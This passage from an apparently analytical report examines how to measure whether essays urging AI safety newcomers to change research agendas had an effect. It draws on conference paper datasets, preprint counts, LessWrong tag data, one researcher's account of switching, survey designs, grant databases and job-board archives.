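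Silva and Oduro's data and the tracker differ on the main topic of early safety papers. Silva and Oduro's "interpretability and understanding" group (nearly all interpretability) fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. In the tracker, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, research on making models resist inputs designed to fool them, and interpretability did not overtake it until 2023.

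The early figures are based on very few papers. Silva and Oduro's 55.9% for 2020 is 19 of 34 papers, so one paper more or less would change the share by about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro flag any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Treating the 34 as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 71%. The tracker has only 26 safety papers for 2020. If robustness was the largest topic that year, at most 12 of them can have been about interpretability.

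Silva and Oduro's other conferences could account for the remaining seven. By 2020, many researchers in language processing were studying what language models represent internally, and they often published at ACL and EMNLP, which the tracker doesn't cover.

Silva and Oduro's definitions also favour interpretability in the early years. They count research on adversarial attacks as safety if it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models. The usual target in 2020 was an image classifier, so this rule excluded most of that year's robustness research. Interpretability research counted even if it studied a toy model, as long as it gave some general insight into how models work. At most six of the 34 papers from 2020 can have been on robustness. With 14 more, robustness would have led by 20 papers to 19, and interpretability's share would have been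 40%. The tracker covers fewer conferences than Silva and Oduro's data but has more than twice as many robustness papers, though some of the difference comes from 2026, which they left out.

This disagreement affects how to judge the effect of Segerie's 2023 essay. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability started with a majority and then lost share, so a further fall after August 2023 would look like an existing trend continuing. In the tracker, interpretability became the largest topic in 2023, so a fall soon after the essay would look like a reversal.

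### Where classifiers disagree

Studies with wider definitions differ even more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 safety and ethics papers by searching for keywords and checking the matches with a language model. Of the 1,882 papers in both data sets that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's first model later put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning.

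Papers on explainability were even less likely to count as safety. Of Roytburg and Miller's 344, Silva and Oduro's model classified 44.5% as reliability and 19% as safety, and split the rest about equally between ethics and general machine learning. A count of interpretability papers depends on this boundary more than any other, because much of the older research on explaining models lies close to it.

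*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mainly peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023. It defines AI safety so broadly that the agendas named in the calls hardly stand out among them. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data.

Topic labels seem fairly reliable once a paper has been included in the study. Silva and Oduro had a second model, from Google's Gemma family, classify samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 85% of the time on a paper's topic group, and equally often on whether its safety or ethics aim was central enough for the paper to stay in the study. Most papers passed the centrality test, so much of the agreement on it would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.83 for topic group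 but only 0.46 for centrality.

Constant error rates in classifying papers make a real change look smaller but don't create one. Suppose a classifier recognises 85% of interpretability papers and wrongly adds 5% of the others. If interpretability's true share fell from 40% to 30%, the measured share would fall from 37% to 29%. Error rates that change over time are more serious. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, agent foundations hardly appears among preprints before 2024, because the term is much newer than the research it describes. A later rise could mean that newcomers had arrived or just that researchers had started using the term.

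### Interpretability's count and share

The preprint counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* allow a year-by-year comparison, shown below. The two columns of counts come from separate searches, so the last column is a ratio and not a true share. (The 657 interpretability preprints from 2025 match the tracker's total for all years only by coincidence.)

| Year | Mechanistic interpretability preprints | Safety preprints | Ratio |
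|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

The count rose every year, and more than doubled in the year after Segerie's essay. Some of this increase reflects growth across computer science. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that the monthly number of computer science papers on arXiv grew by 25.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, perhaps partly because AI tools helped each author write more. At that rate, the 125 interpretability preprints of 2023 would have grown to about 196 in 2025, less than a third of the actual number.

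The ratio fell at first, by five percentage points in 2023 and two more in 2024, but this is weak evidence that newcomers heeded Segerie's essay. The larger fall came in 2023, when the essay had been out for only the last four and a half months of the year, too short a time for many newcomers to change direction, do the research and post a paper. The ratio rose again in 2025, when people who entered the field after reading the essay should have been publishing in larger numbers. That rise is also weak evidence that the call in Wentworth's December 2024 essay backfired, because many of the 2025 papers may have used tools like the large open set of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024.

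In Silva and Oduro's conference data, interpretability and understanding grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, a 22-fold rise, but its share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The share fell because all other safety topics together grew faster, from 15 papers to about 865, especially research on attacking and constraining language models. This could have happened without anyone leaving interpretability or fewer people joining it.

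The two sources also show opposite recent trends. In Silva and Oduro's data, the group made up 40% of safety papers for 2021 to 2024 combined, then 32.5% in 2025. The equivalent preprint ratio rose from 14% to 17%. One reason may be that the preprint search covered mechanistic interpretability and a few specific techniques, while Silva and Oduro counted interpretability in general. Mechanistic work could have grown quickly while older kinds of interpretability research grew slowly. Someone could cite the conference data alone to argue that newcomers had heeded the calls, or the preprints alone to argue the opposite.

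Agent foundations shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Silva and Oduro's data include 6 papers on the topic in 2020 and about 8 in 2025, so conference authors did not abandon it, but almost none of the field's growth went there. As a result, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, which by itself looks like the abandonment that Nguyen and Barnett described in *PSA*.

A topic count would also miss most responses to the DeepMind essay's call for interpretability researchers to change their methods. Silva and Oduro recorded methods and evidence separately from topics, which is more useful here. About 820 of the safety papers used evidence from model internals, but only 761 had interpretability as their main topic, so at least 59 used internals in research on something else. A rise in such papers would be one sign of a response. To measure the rest, the classifier would also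 have to record whether authors compared their method with a simpler one.

### Publication delay

Conference papers take a long time to reflect a newcomer's decision. The table below shows the timeline for someone who reads a call soon after publication, joins the next cohort of a fellowship such as MATS, and quickly submits a paper, about four months after starting.

| Call | Starts research | First submission | Conference |
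|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie, August 2023 | January 2024 | NeurIPS, May 2024 | December 2024 |
| Wentworth, December 2024 | June 2025 | ICLR, September 2025 | April 2026 |
| DeepMind, December 2025 | June 2026 | ICLR, autumn 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| *PSA*, June 2026 | January 2027 | NeurIPS, May 2027 | December 2027 |

Many people would take longer to get a paper into a conference, because the three conferences in the tracker accept 20% to 30% of submissions and each resubmission adds several months.

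The delay makes conference years misleading. The tracker's safety count jumped from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, just after Segerie's essay. But authors had to submit to ICLR 2024 by the end of September 2023 and to ICML 2024 by early February, so even the quickest newcomers to respond could have appeared only at NeurIPS that year. The tracker's latest papers come from ICML in July 2026, so it has no useful data on responses to the DeepMind essay or *PSA*. Its total of 999 safety papers for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, which publishes more papers than either of the other two conferences. Comparing 2026 so far with all of 2025 would therefore understate growth, and could also distort topic shares if the conferences attract different topics.

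Authors can post a preprint as soon as they finish a paper. Dating each conference paper by its first preprint would therefore remove most of the delay between submission and conference, but not the time spent on the research.

### How few of the papers come from the calls' audience

Most people who write safety papers for conferences may never have seen the calls. The tracker's makers searched the first page and acknowledgements of each paper for safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check the matches. They retrieved the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026, and 150 of these (16%) had a verified connection. They estimate that their search misses about 10% of such connections, and correcting for this would raise the share to about 17%. In 2019, five papers out of nine had a verified connection.

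The calls circulated mainly among people who apply for fellowships, attend alignment clubs or work at safety organisations, and those people write a small and shrinking part of the conference literature. The other authors may still know of LessWrong, and a doctoral student without safety funding can still read Segerie.

A large response from people with a verified connection would barely change the totals. If interpretability's share of the papers with a verified connection fell from 40% to 20%, and everyone else's choices stayed the same, its share of all safety papers would fall by about three percentage points. If newcomers wrote half of the connected papers and only they responded, the fall would be half as large. Counting university authors new to the topic could easily produce a larger change in either direction.

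The same labels could help identify the relevant papers. Counting one main organisation per paper, MATS has more safety papers in the tracker than any other organisation, and most of them come from people early in their careers in the field. But there are only 48 across all years, and in a year with a dozen papers, one paper changes a topic's share by about eight percentage points.

### Work that never reaches a conference

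The proceedings leave out a lot of research, including work on control. At MATS in summer 2026, 627 people applied to control and oversight streams, but the tracker has only nine control papers from nearly eight years. Some control research may be under other labels, such as monitoring (53 papers) or safeguards (199). Much of the rest appears in workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, which the tracker does not cover. A newcomer who left interpretability for control could therefore lower the interpretability count without raising any other.

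A database can omit all of an organisation's papers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open index of research, so they collected them from the company's website. Anthropic has published some of the best-known interpretability research there, and leaving it out would make the interpretability agenda look smaller than it is.

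Blog posts are harder to include because nobody agrees on which of them count as research. Arb Research included both posts and papers in its *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*. It tried to cover early-stage work that is hard to explain, but says it mostly failed and ended up with problems on which people can already write a paper. This gap makes Wentworth's call especially hard to test, because it points people towards problems that may give them nothing to publish.

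Preprints would fill part of the gap, but Roytburg and Miller left them out for reasons that also apply here. Preprints have not passed peer review, and many are conference submissions, so a combined count could include the same work twice. Matching titles catches many duplicates but misses some because authors rename their papers. The tracker's makers could not retrieve 45 safety papers from ICML 2026 because their titles had changed too much between versions.

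### The topic of an author's first safety paper

A better measure would be based on each author's earliest safety paper, recorded by topic and dated by its first appearance online. Interpretability's share of these first papers would then show what people entered the field to do. An ordinary count can hide newcomers' choices because it includes the output of established researchers.

*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses a similar method to study where new researchers in natural language processing publish. After separating people who share a name, it dates each researcher's entry to the year of their first paper on the subject as first author (usually the person who did most of the work). It counts only those who went on to write at least three such papers, which gives 3,568 entrants between 2019 and 2024.

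The three-paper rule excludes people who wrote one paper and moved on, which fits the idea of a newcomer as someone choosing a sustained direction. But it would also exclude most people in safety, since only 22% of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data had written two or more of the safety and ethics papers. Recent years would be hard to compare with earlier ones, because someone who entered in 2025 has had less time to write three papers than someone who entered in 2022. A fairer rule would give every cohort the same period, such as by requiring a second safety paper within 18 months of the first. Researchers would still have to wait 18 months to count the latest entrants.

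The search has to start well before the first year of interest. If the data began in 2023, every established researcher who published that year would look like a newcomer. The search should also cover preprints and major forum posts, because an author's first conference paper on safety may come a year or two after their first real work in the field. It would be best to report separately on authors with links to safety organisations or fellowships, because they are most likely to have encountered a call.

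A newcomer's first paper still reflects the mentor's choice as well as their own, since many fellows don't get the stream they most wanted, so it would help to look at the second paper too. If more people than before started in interpretability and then wrote their next paper on something else, a call could have influenced them even though its effect wasn't visible in their first papers.

If each of the 150 connected papers from 2026 introduced two newcomers, the year would have only 300. With interpretability's share at around 40%, chance alone could move it up or down by as much as eight percentage points between two such years, using the usual 95% range. Comparing two years would therefore not reveal the effect of an essay that moved 2% of newcomers, though it would easily show a drop from 40% to 25%. The tracker's makers have published the papers, their topics and the code, so someone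 looking for such a drop would only need to add preprints and each author's earlier work.

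## Forum posts and newcomers' own accounts

Forum posts appear much sooner than papers, sometimes within days of the work. All four calls came out on LessWrong, so people who post there are more likely to have seen them than the average conference author. LessWrong also tags posts by topic, so anyone can count an agenda's posts by month. Occasionally a newcomer explains in a post why they changed direction, which is the most direct evidence of what caused the change.

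### How a post gets its tag

Under LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*, any user can add any tag to any post, including someone else's. Adding a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant. Other users can vote for or against it, and votes from users with more karma (points earned on the site) count for more. The post keeps the tag as long as the total stays above zero. Staff can overrule the vote and make the final decision on which tags exist.

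The Alignment Forum, a sister site for vetted researchers, has its own page for the same tag, *Interpretability (ML & AI)*. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so adding the two sites' counts would count many posts twice.

Tags are meant to help readers find good posts, so they are an uneven record of research. The FAQ tells users not to bother tagging low-quality posts and almost never to tag events, but recent additions in one log of Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* tag included an event invitation, an advert for a fellowship, and a post titled *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. A simple count would include all three as activity in agent foundations. Other posts lack tags they should have. In *Please tag your posts*, a user of the EA Forum, which has a similar system, complains that many highly relevant posts have no tag.

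Posts are also sometimes tagged long after publication. In its *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, LessWrong invited volunteers to add missing tags to older posts. According to the site's log for the interpretability tag, a user called crayhippo tagged a June 2023 post by Liam Carroll in April 2024. Carroll's post is one of only seven interpretability posts from June 2023 in the count below. The counts for recent months may therefore rise as volunteers add missing tags.

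A tag's meaning can also change over time, because people apply tags without reading the description and any user can edit the description. A user last edited the one on LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page in September 2026, three months after *PSA* appeared. Anyone studying the response to *PSA* should check whether that edit changed which posts belong under the tag.

### Interpretability posts around the calls

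LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page lists tagged posts with their dates and scores. The table compares the six months before each of three calls with the six months after. It leaves out the month of publication for Segerie and Wentworth, but counts December 2025 as "after" for the DeepMind essay because it came out on the 1st. The figures cover about 93% of the list, so they are slightly low.

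| Call | Posts before | Posts after | Change | Scoring 10 or more, before | Scoring 10 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segerie, August 2023 | 135 | 106 | −21% | 120 | 84 |
| Wentworth, December 2024 | 122 | 133 | +9% | 91 | 86 |
| DeepMind, December 2025 | 116 | 193 | +66% | 60 | 83 |

The evidence is weak that newcomers heeded Segerie, ignored Wentworth or rushed into interpretability after the DeepMind essay, although all three seem true at first glance.

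The fall after Segerie's essay is partly due to an unusually busy month before it. In February 2023, Stephen Casper posted at least 11 parts of a series that was largely critical of interpretability research. Without those posts, the fall is from 124 to 106, or 15%. Posting stayed low, with 207 posts in 2024, down from 258 in 2023. But the number of mechanistic interpretability preprints in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* doubled between those two years, so researchers may have been publishing in different places instead of leaving the agenda.

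One person accounts for the small rise after Wentworth's essay. Dmitry Vaintrob wrote 12 of the 24 posts in January 2025, as part of a personal challenge to write about alignment theory throughout the month. Without his posts, the six-month total would be 121, almost exactly what it was before the essay.

The rise after DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is larger and harder to dismiss. However, 54 of the 77 extra posts scored below 10 points, and the monthly count had already jumped from 19 in November to 36 in December, too soon for the essay to have prompted much new research. More posts also wouldn't show that researchers ignored the essay, because it asked them to work differently, and many who did so would keep using the tag.

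Counting only posts with at least 10 points removes a lot of noise, but it also makes the count depend on how readers vote. If an essay persuades readers that interpretability is overrated, they may give interpretability posts fewer votes. Fewer posts would then reach the cutoff, even if people wrote just as many posts of the same quality.

Chance variation is also large. The monthly count ranged from 7 in June 2023 to 53 in July 2026, then fell to 26 the next month. If posts were independent, a difference as large as the one between 135 and 106 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The true probability is higher because people often publish posts in series.

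### When criticism counts as activity

An essay against an agenda usually has that agenda's tag, and so do many of the replies. Segerie's essay, for example, has the interpretability tag. Judging by their titles, at least five of the 106 posts in the "after" period were about whether or how interpretability is useful, including a published discussion between Segerie and the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq. These make little difference to the interpretability count, but five such posts could look like a boom in a smaller agenda.

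AI control may be more vulnerable to this problem. The first post on LessWrong's *AI Control* page is Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which has 429 points and 85 comments. He published it in January 2025, less than a month after his complaint about the whole field. If control posts increased that spring, some of the increase could have come from people arguing with him.

Nobody seems to have published monthly counts for AI control or agent foundations, although LessWrong has the same kind of dated list for both. To make them comparable with the interpretability figures, a researcher would need to:

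- Retrieve every post with the Interpretability, AI Control, Agent Foundations or general AI tag since January 2022, with its date, score and full list of authors, and the date on which it received each tag.
- Keep only tags that users applied within 60 days of publication, so that old and new posts have had the same chance to get one.
- Count posts by month, and divide each agenda's total by the number of posts with the general AI tag. LessWrong tries to apply that tag to every relevant post, which makes it a better denominator than the narrower tags.
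- Compare the six full months on either side of each call. For *PSA*, the later period ends in December 2026.

This query would give an agenda's share of forum activity, but measuring newcomers requires further corrections. Most importantly, the researcher should count only people posting alignment research for the first time. That would exclude Casper, Vaintrob and anyone else who already had a research direction. The tag page shows authors' names only for single-author posts, so the researcher would have to collect co-authors' names from the posts themselves. Otherwise the count would miss many fellows, who often publish with a partner or mentor.

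Someone new to LessWrong is not necessarily a newcomer to alignment research. One post from May 2026 is subtitled *A Hypothesis from Outside the Field*. Its author may later work in alignment or may never post again. As with papers, requiring a second post within a fixed period would exclude people who were only trying out an idea.

Next, reviewers should read the posts and separate reports of research from commentary, job adverts and events. A post would count as research if it reported an experiment, a proof or a new method. Replies to the call should go in their own category, even if they don't link to it. The reviewers should not see the dates, because knowing that a post came out just after the call might make it look more like a reply.

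Even a careful count of forum posts would, like a count of papers, miss work that people publish elsewhere or not at all. It would also give too much weight to short projects, since a one-month fellowship project can easily produce two or three posts. Counting each author only once every six months would reduce that problem.

### Daniel Tan's change of direction

Tan's *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024) is an unusually full account of leaving an agenda. By "prosaic interpretability" Tan meant learning how models think mainly through experiments, without relying on a theory of what happens inside them. Tan had taken part in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream and worked on circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, with disappointing results. A search for the circuits that make a small Google model refuse requests also found little. Tan blamed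 six months without much progress on a lack of good mentorship, poor self-management and, above all, weak motivation. Tan was about to join MATS again, this time with Owain Evans, whose research Tan admired for what it revealed about models' general behaviour.

Tan's post came out on 30 December 2024, the same month as Wentworth's essay, but the essay almost certainly didn't prompt Tan's switch. Tan had already published *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* in July, and a fellowship starting in January would normally have chosen its fellows before late December. A study that matched switches to calls by date would probably still credit the switch to Wentworth.

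Segerie's influence is harder to rule out, because his essay had been available for almost a year when Tan published those doubts. Tan mentions neither Segerie's essay nor Wentworth's, but clearly knew about the wider argument, noting that longtime critics of interpretability were retracting their doubts. Tan found it frustrating to leave just as others were becoming more optimistic. This is some evidence that Tan wasn't simply following opinion, though an argument can influence someone long after they have forgotten where they read it.

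According to the comments under *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan had strongly considered two other MATS streams, whose mentors had studied planning inside networks that play games, and would have been "pretty happy" in either. Even with the same doubts, Tan might have stayed in interpretability if their preference among mentors had been slightly different.

Tan's stated reasons also changed somewhat in the comments. One commenter thought that advanced AI would probably arrive before mechanistic interpretability could explain the largest systems. Tan agreed that this was the crux, but had put more weight in the post on disappointing results and personal fit. All of these reasons may be sincere, but a researcher who read only the post would rank them differently from one who also read the comments.

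Tan also told a commenter that people who weren't already heavily invested in mechanistic interpretability probably shouldn't invest more. So a personal account of switching can also serve as a call to leave, and can influence readers who have never seen the better-known essays.

A count by topic could fail to show even this switch. One commenter objected that Evans's papers were not really about model internals and suggested names such as "LLM behavioural science". Tan accepted the point about internals but wanted to keep the word "interpretability". If Tan's later posts carried the interpretability tag, the monthly count would show no departure.

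### What personal accounts leave out

People who read a call and carried on as before have little reason to write about it. If 400 newcomers read an essay and 40 of them change direction, ten of those 40 might write about leaving and ten of the other 360 about staying. Someone reading all 20 accounts would think that the essay had moved half its readers, when it had moved a tenth.

Newcomers can also misremember why they changed direction. There are usually several causes, such as a failed project, a friend's opinion and an offer from a particular mentor, and people naturally arrange them afterwards into a story in which an argument led to the decision. A well-known essay fits easily into that story, even if the person read it after deciding. Tan's account is more credible than most because it includes unflattering reasons and came out before the new work began.

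Applications are worse evidence than blog posts on this point. An applicant to a control stream has an obvious reason to say they find the case for control convincing, and to leave out that interpretability was their first choice. Mentors may have written or publicly endorsed a call to leave crowded agendas, so applicants can easily appear well informed by agreeing with it.

A survey could reach people who never write about their decisions, but no public survey seems to have asked newcomers which arguments changed their research direction. MATS has asked fellows how much control they had over their projects, so questions about influences would be a natural addition. These three would avoid some of the faults of personal accounts:

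1. "If every research area on this list had a good mentor with a free place for you, which would you choose today? Which would be your second choice?"
2. "Which other area came closest to being your choice, and what would have had to be different for you to choose it?"
3. "Which of these texts have you read at least half of? For each one, did it make you more likely to work on the area it discusses, less likely, or neither?"

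The first question should go to all applicants, including those the programme rejects, when they apply and again six months later. Comparing the two answers would show who had changed their mind without relying on their memory. The wording also separates what people want to work on from the places available to them.

The second question applies to people who stayed as well as people who switched, and it doesn't imply that an essay should have influenced them. It would have shown how close Tan came to choosing another stream. Respondents should answer in their own words, and whoever sorts the answers should not know which texts each respondent had read.

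The third question should come last, so that the titles don't influence the earlier answers. The list should include two invented titles to catch people who claim to have read more than they have. If 40% say they have read a real essay and 10% say they have read an invented one, about 33% have probably read the real one. This assumes that people who haven't read the real essay claim to have done so at the same 10% rate, so a tenth of the other 67% make up the remaining 7%.

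An organisation outside the fellowship should collect the answers and promise applicants that mentors will never see individual responses. Some applicants will still be cautious, especially before they know whether they have a place. Comparing each applicant's first answer with the streams they applied to would give a rough idea of how often applications don't reflect people's real preferences.

The survey could then compare how often people changed direction, depending on whether they had read a call. But people who chose to read an essay against interpretability may already have been thinking of leaving, and only assigning the reading at random would remove that difference.

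## Grants, job postings and headcounts

Surveys can record what newcomers want to work on, while records of grants, jobs and staff show the outcome after funders and employers have made their own choices. A grant application shows what a researcher wants to do, or at least what they think a funder will pay for, while an award shows what the funder chose. Funders publish much less about applications than about awards. A job advert shows what an employer wants. A headcount shows how many people work in an agenda at one moment, and most of them chose it some time ago.

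### Trace and the public lists of grants

The easiest place to look up awards is Trace, an AI safety grants database from Manifund, a platform where people apply for funding in public. According to *Announcing Trace*, it launched with more than 4,500 grants dating back to 2003, worth $2.8 billion in total, from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Anyone can download the whole database and add up grants by funder, recipient, year or cause area.

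The cause-area tags are the data's main weakness for studying agendas. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of them and that some may be wrong. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, the Trace entry for a charity that trains reporters, tags a September 2026 grant "training pipelines" and several grants from June "advocacy". Both tags describe the charity reasonably, but a total for advocacy would include the June grants and miss the September one. Separating interpretability grants from control grants would require finer labels, and the grant descriptions don't always help. For example, the stated purpose of the September grant, worth $807,000, is "general support".

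The number of grants can be as misleading as the tags. The same entry includes a $50 donation, which counts as one grant, as does the $807,000. A single funder can also change the total substantially. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants to people entering the field, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, all but 27 of them that year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to support many individuals, made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 and 20 in 2025, and then closed. The number of newcomers would therefore appear to surge or collapse depending on which of these funders was counted, regardless of what the newcomers wanted to study.

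Adding up money instead of counting grants creates a different problem, because a few very large grants dominate the total and some are missing from public lists. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the biggest funder of AI safety. On 1 November 2026 its public list showed 75 grants that year from its main AI fund, worth $240.6 million. Manifund found that three grants Coefficient Giving had itself announced were missing from the list. They were $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control; and $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on safety. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 listed grants, and anyone relying on the list would badly underestimate the money going to control.

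Trace uses estimates to fill gaps for funders that report little. For example, it puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's total giving at $47 million, but itemised grants make up only 9% of that, and the rest has no recorded topic.

Funders also revise their grant lists. Over two weeks in autumn 2026, the 2025 total for a second Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Two researchers who downloaded the list two weeks apart could therefore find different trends. Researchers should at least save and date their copies.

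### Awards without the rejected applications

Even a complete list of awards would leave out most applicants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reports more than 800 applications to the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The announcement does not break the applications down by topic.

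If 12 of the 60 funded projects were on interpretability and the topics of the 740 rejected applications are unknown, there could have been anywhere from 12 to 752 interpretability applications, or 1.5% to 94% of the total. The true figure is surely nowhere near either end, but the awards can't narrow the range.

Awards can move in the opposite direction from applications. A funder might receive 200 applications on interpretability and 50 on control, and make ten grants in each area. If an essay then persuades 50 of the interpretability applicants to switch, the next round would have 150 applications on interpretability and 100 on control. But if the funder has meanwhile decided that control has enough money and makes only five grants there, control grants would halve while applications doubled.

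Many grants don't begin with an application. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes recruiting founders as part of the job. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it approved the money for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Such a grant is good evidence of what the funder thinks is neglected, and possible evidence that a call persuaded the funder. Any newcomers come later, if the new institute hires them.

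An agenda's funding, like its number of papers, can rise while its share of the total falls. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. If it does, an agenda whose share halved between 2024 and 2026 would still receive about three times as much money in 2026 as in 2024.

Researchers can examine the rejected applications from one recent grant round. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round for projects that reduce existential risk from AI, open to individuals, people changing careers and exploratory work. The round drew 581 applications and funded 33, after screening out 143. Brooks (2026) explained in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that applications would be mostly public, so a researcher could sort nearly all of them by agenda and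 see which applicants were new to the field.

The round opened on 29 June 2026, 17 days after *PSA* appeared, so some applicants could have been responding to it. But there was no earlier round to compare it with, and there hasn't been another since. Applicants also knew who the reviewers were, and one of them, Gavin Leech of Arb Research, had said he was looking for critiques and evaluations, among other things. That probably influenced some applications.

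### Calls for proposals that name their topics

Funders influence which applications they receive by naming the topics they want. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. It starred its eight favourites and put a dagger beside three areas for which it would have a high bar. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose a starred one.

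The funder starred tests of AI control and practical uses of a model's internals. It put daggers on more transparent architectures, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It left better ways to identify features inside a model unmarked. If most applications were on control and applied interpretability, and few were on superintelligence, researchers might simply have followed the funder's instructions, even if they appeared to have accepted some redirection calls and ignored others.

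Open Philanthropy closed applications in April 2025, more than seven months before the DeepMind essay, and expected projects to last between six months and two years. Many of the resulting papers would therefore come out after the essay and could easily be mistaken for responses to it.

How a funder divides the field affects how many applications each topic receives. Seven of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's list came under model transparency, so people choosing areas at random would have sent a third of their applications there. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

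Applying also took little effort. The first stage was a 300-word expression of interest. People could submit several, and Open Philanthropy welcomed them even from those who weren't sure they would accept the money. It called the request partly an experiment to learn about demand for safety funding, but it doesn't seem to have published how many applications it received, in total or by topic.

The problem is most obvious when a fund covers a single topic. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. According to Manifund, more than 100 people applied to its first round and eight received money. A yearly count of applications to the fund would jump from zero to over 100. Some of those people may have taken up corrigibility because an essay convinced them. Others had probably worked on it for years, or had described an existing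 project in new terms to fit the fund.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions for particular academic disciplines, though UK AISI also welcomes projects outside the list. This approach brought in people whom the forum essays were unlikely to reach. In one funded project, economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere will apply the theory of incentives to controlling AI. They may well be new to alignment, but it is more likely that they came because UK AISI asked for economists than because of a LessWrong post. A second funding round might have shown how interest was changing. UK AISI had planned to open one in summer 2026, but has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

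Funders could learn more by adding a version of the first survey question to their forms: "What would you have proposed if every topic had an equal chance of funding?"

### Rebuilding a series of job adverts

For jobs, the natural starting point is the board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which covers many employers in AI safety. A board shows only what is open today, so a researcher would have to reconstruct the past from saved copies:

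1. Collect old copies of the board from the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of web pages, and save a new copy every week from now on. Some archived copies may lack the listings, if the site loaded them separately from the page.
2. Choose a fixed set of employers and collect their archived careers pages as well. Otherwise, a board that starts covering more employers will seem to show rising demand.
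3. Record each advert's full text, its closing date, the number of places, and the first and last dates on which it appears.
4. Merge adverts that have the same employer and nearly the same text, even if their titles differ.
5. Sort the jobs by agenda according to the duties in the text, and keep a separate category for those that could belong to several.
6. Count each vacancy once, in the month when it first appears.

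The last step matters because the number of adverts in a saved copy of a job board depends on how long they stay up as well as how often employers post them. Suppose employers advertise 12 interpretability jobs and 12 control jobs a year. If an interpretability job takes one month to fill and a control job takes six, an average copy will show one interpretability advert and six control adverts. Demand would look six times as high in control, even though employers were trying to hire the same number of people in each field.

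Job adverts are often duplicated. In late 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) was recruiting people to choose technical safety grants, with a deadline of 24 November. Open Philanthropy's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025) covered three grades, and one job board still showed it more than six months after posting it. What appears to be the same advert (Open Philanthropy, 2025) was on a second board. Counting each grade on each board gives six vacancies, while merging them all gives one, and either figure may differ from the number of people hired. The employer has since changed its name, so sorting by name would split its adverts into two series. A search for words like "technical" and "research" would also probably count these grantmaking jobs as research.

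Some adverts are evergreen: an employer leaves them up permanently to collect names. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles but invited general expressions of interest. An automatic count could treat that invitation as a vacancy every month for years. A fair rule would exclude adverts that name no particular role and check the rest for changes in wording. It would not exclude adverts just because they are old, since a senior job can stay open for a long time.

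Vague titles are harder to fix. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, advertised for up to three fellows to start in 2027, with alignment and interpretability among its priorities. The advert could therefore lead to anywhere from zero to three interpretability hires, and nobody will know the number until the fellows arrive. The advert was also missing from the organisation's own job board, so someone who had saved only the board would have missed it.

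When a job advert disappears, the employer may have filled the job or cancelled it. Checking staff pages a few months later would often show which happened, and would also show whether anyone hired was a newcomer or had moved from another safety organisation.

The second possibility is likely, given what employers say they need. A review of posts and documents about hiring, compiled in spring 2026, found plenty of junior researchers but a shortage of senior ones who could supervise them. Hiring managers wanted people who could contribute without much supervision, and research managers were especially hard to find. The review also cited an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half the jobs at AI labs required information security skills. Adverts for control researchers could therefore increase while newcomers persuaded to work on control still find few openings.

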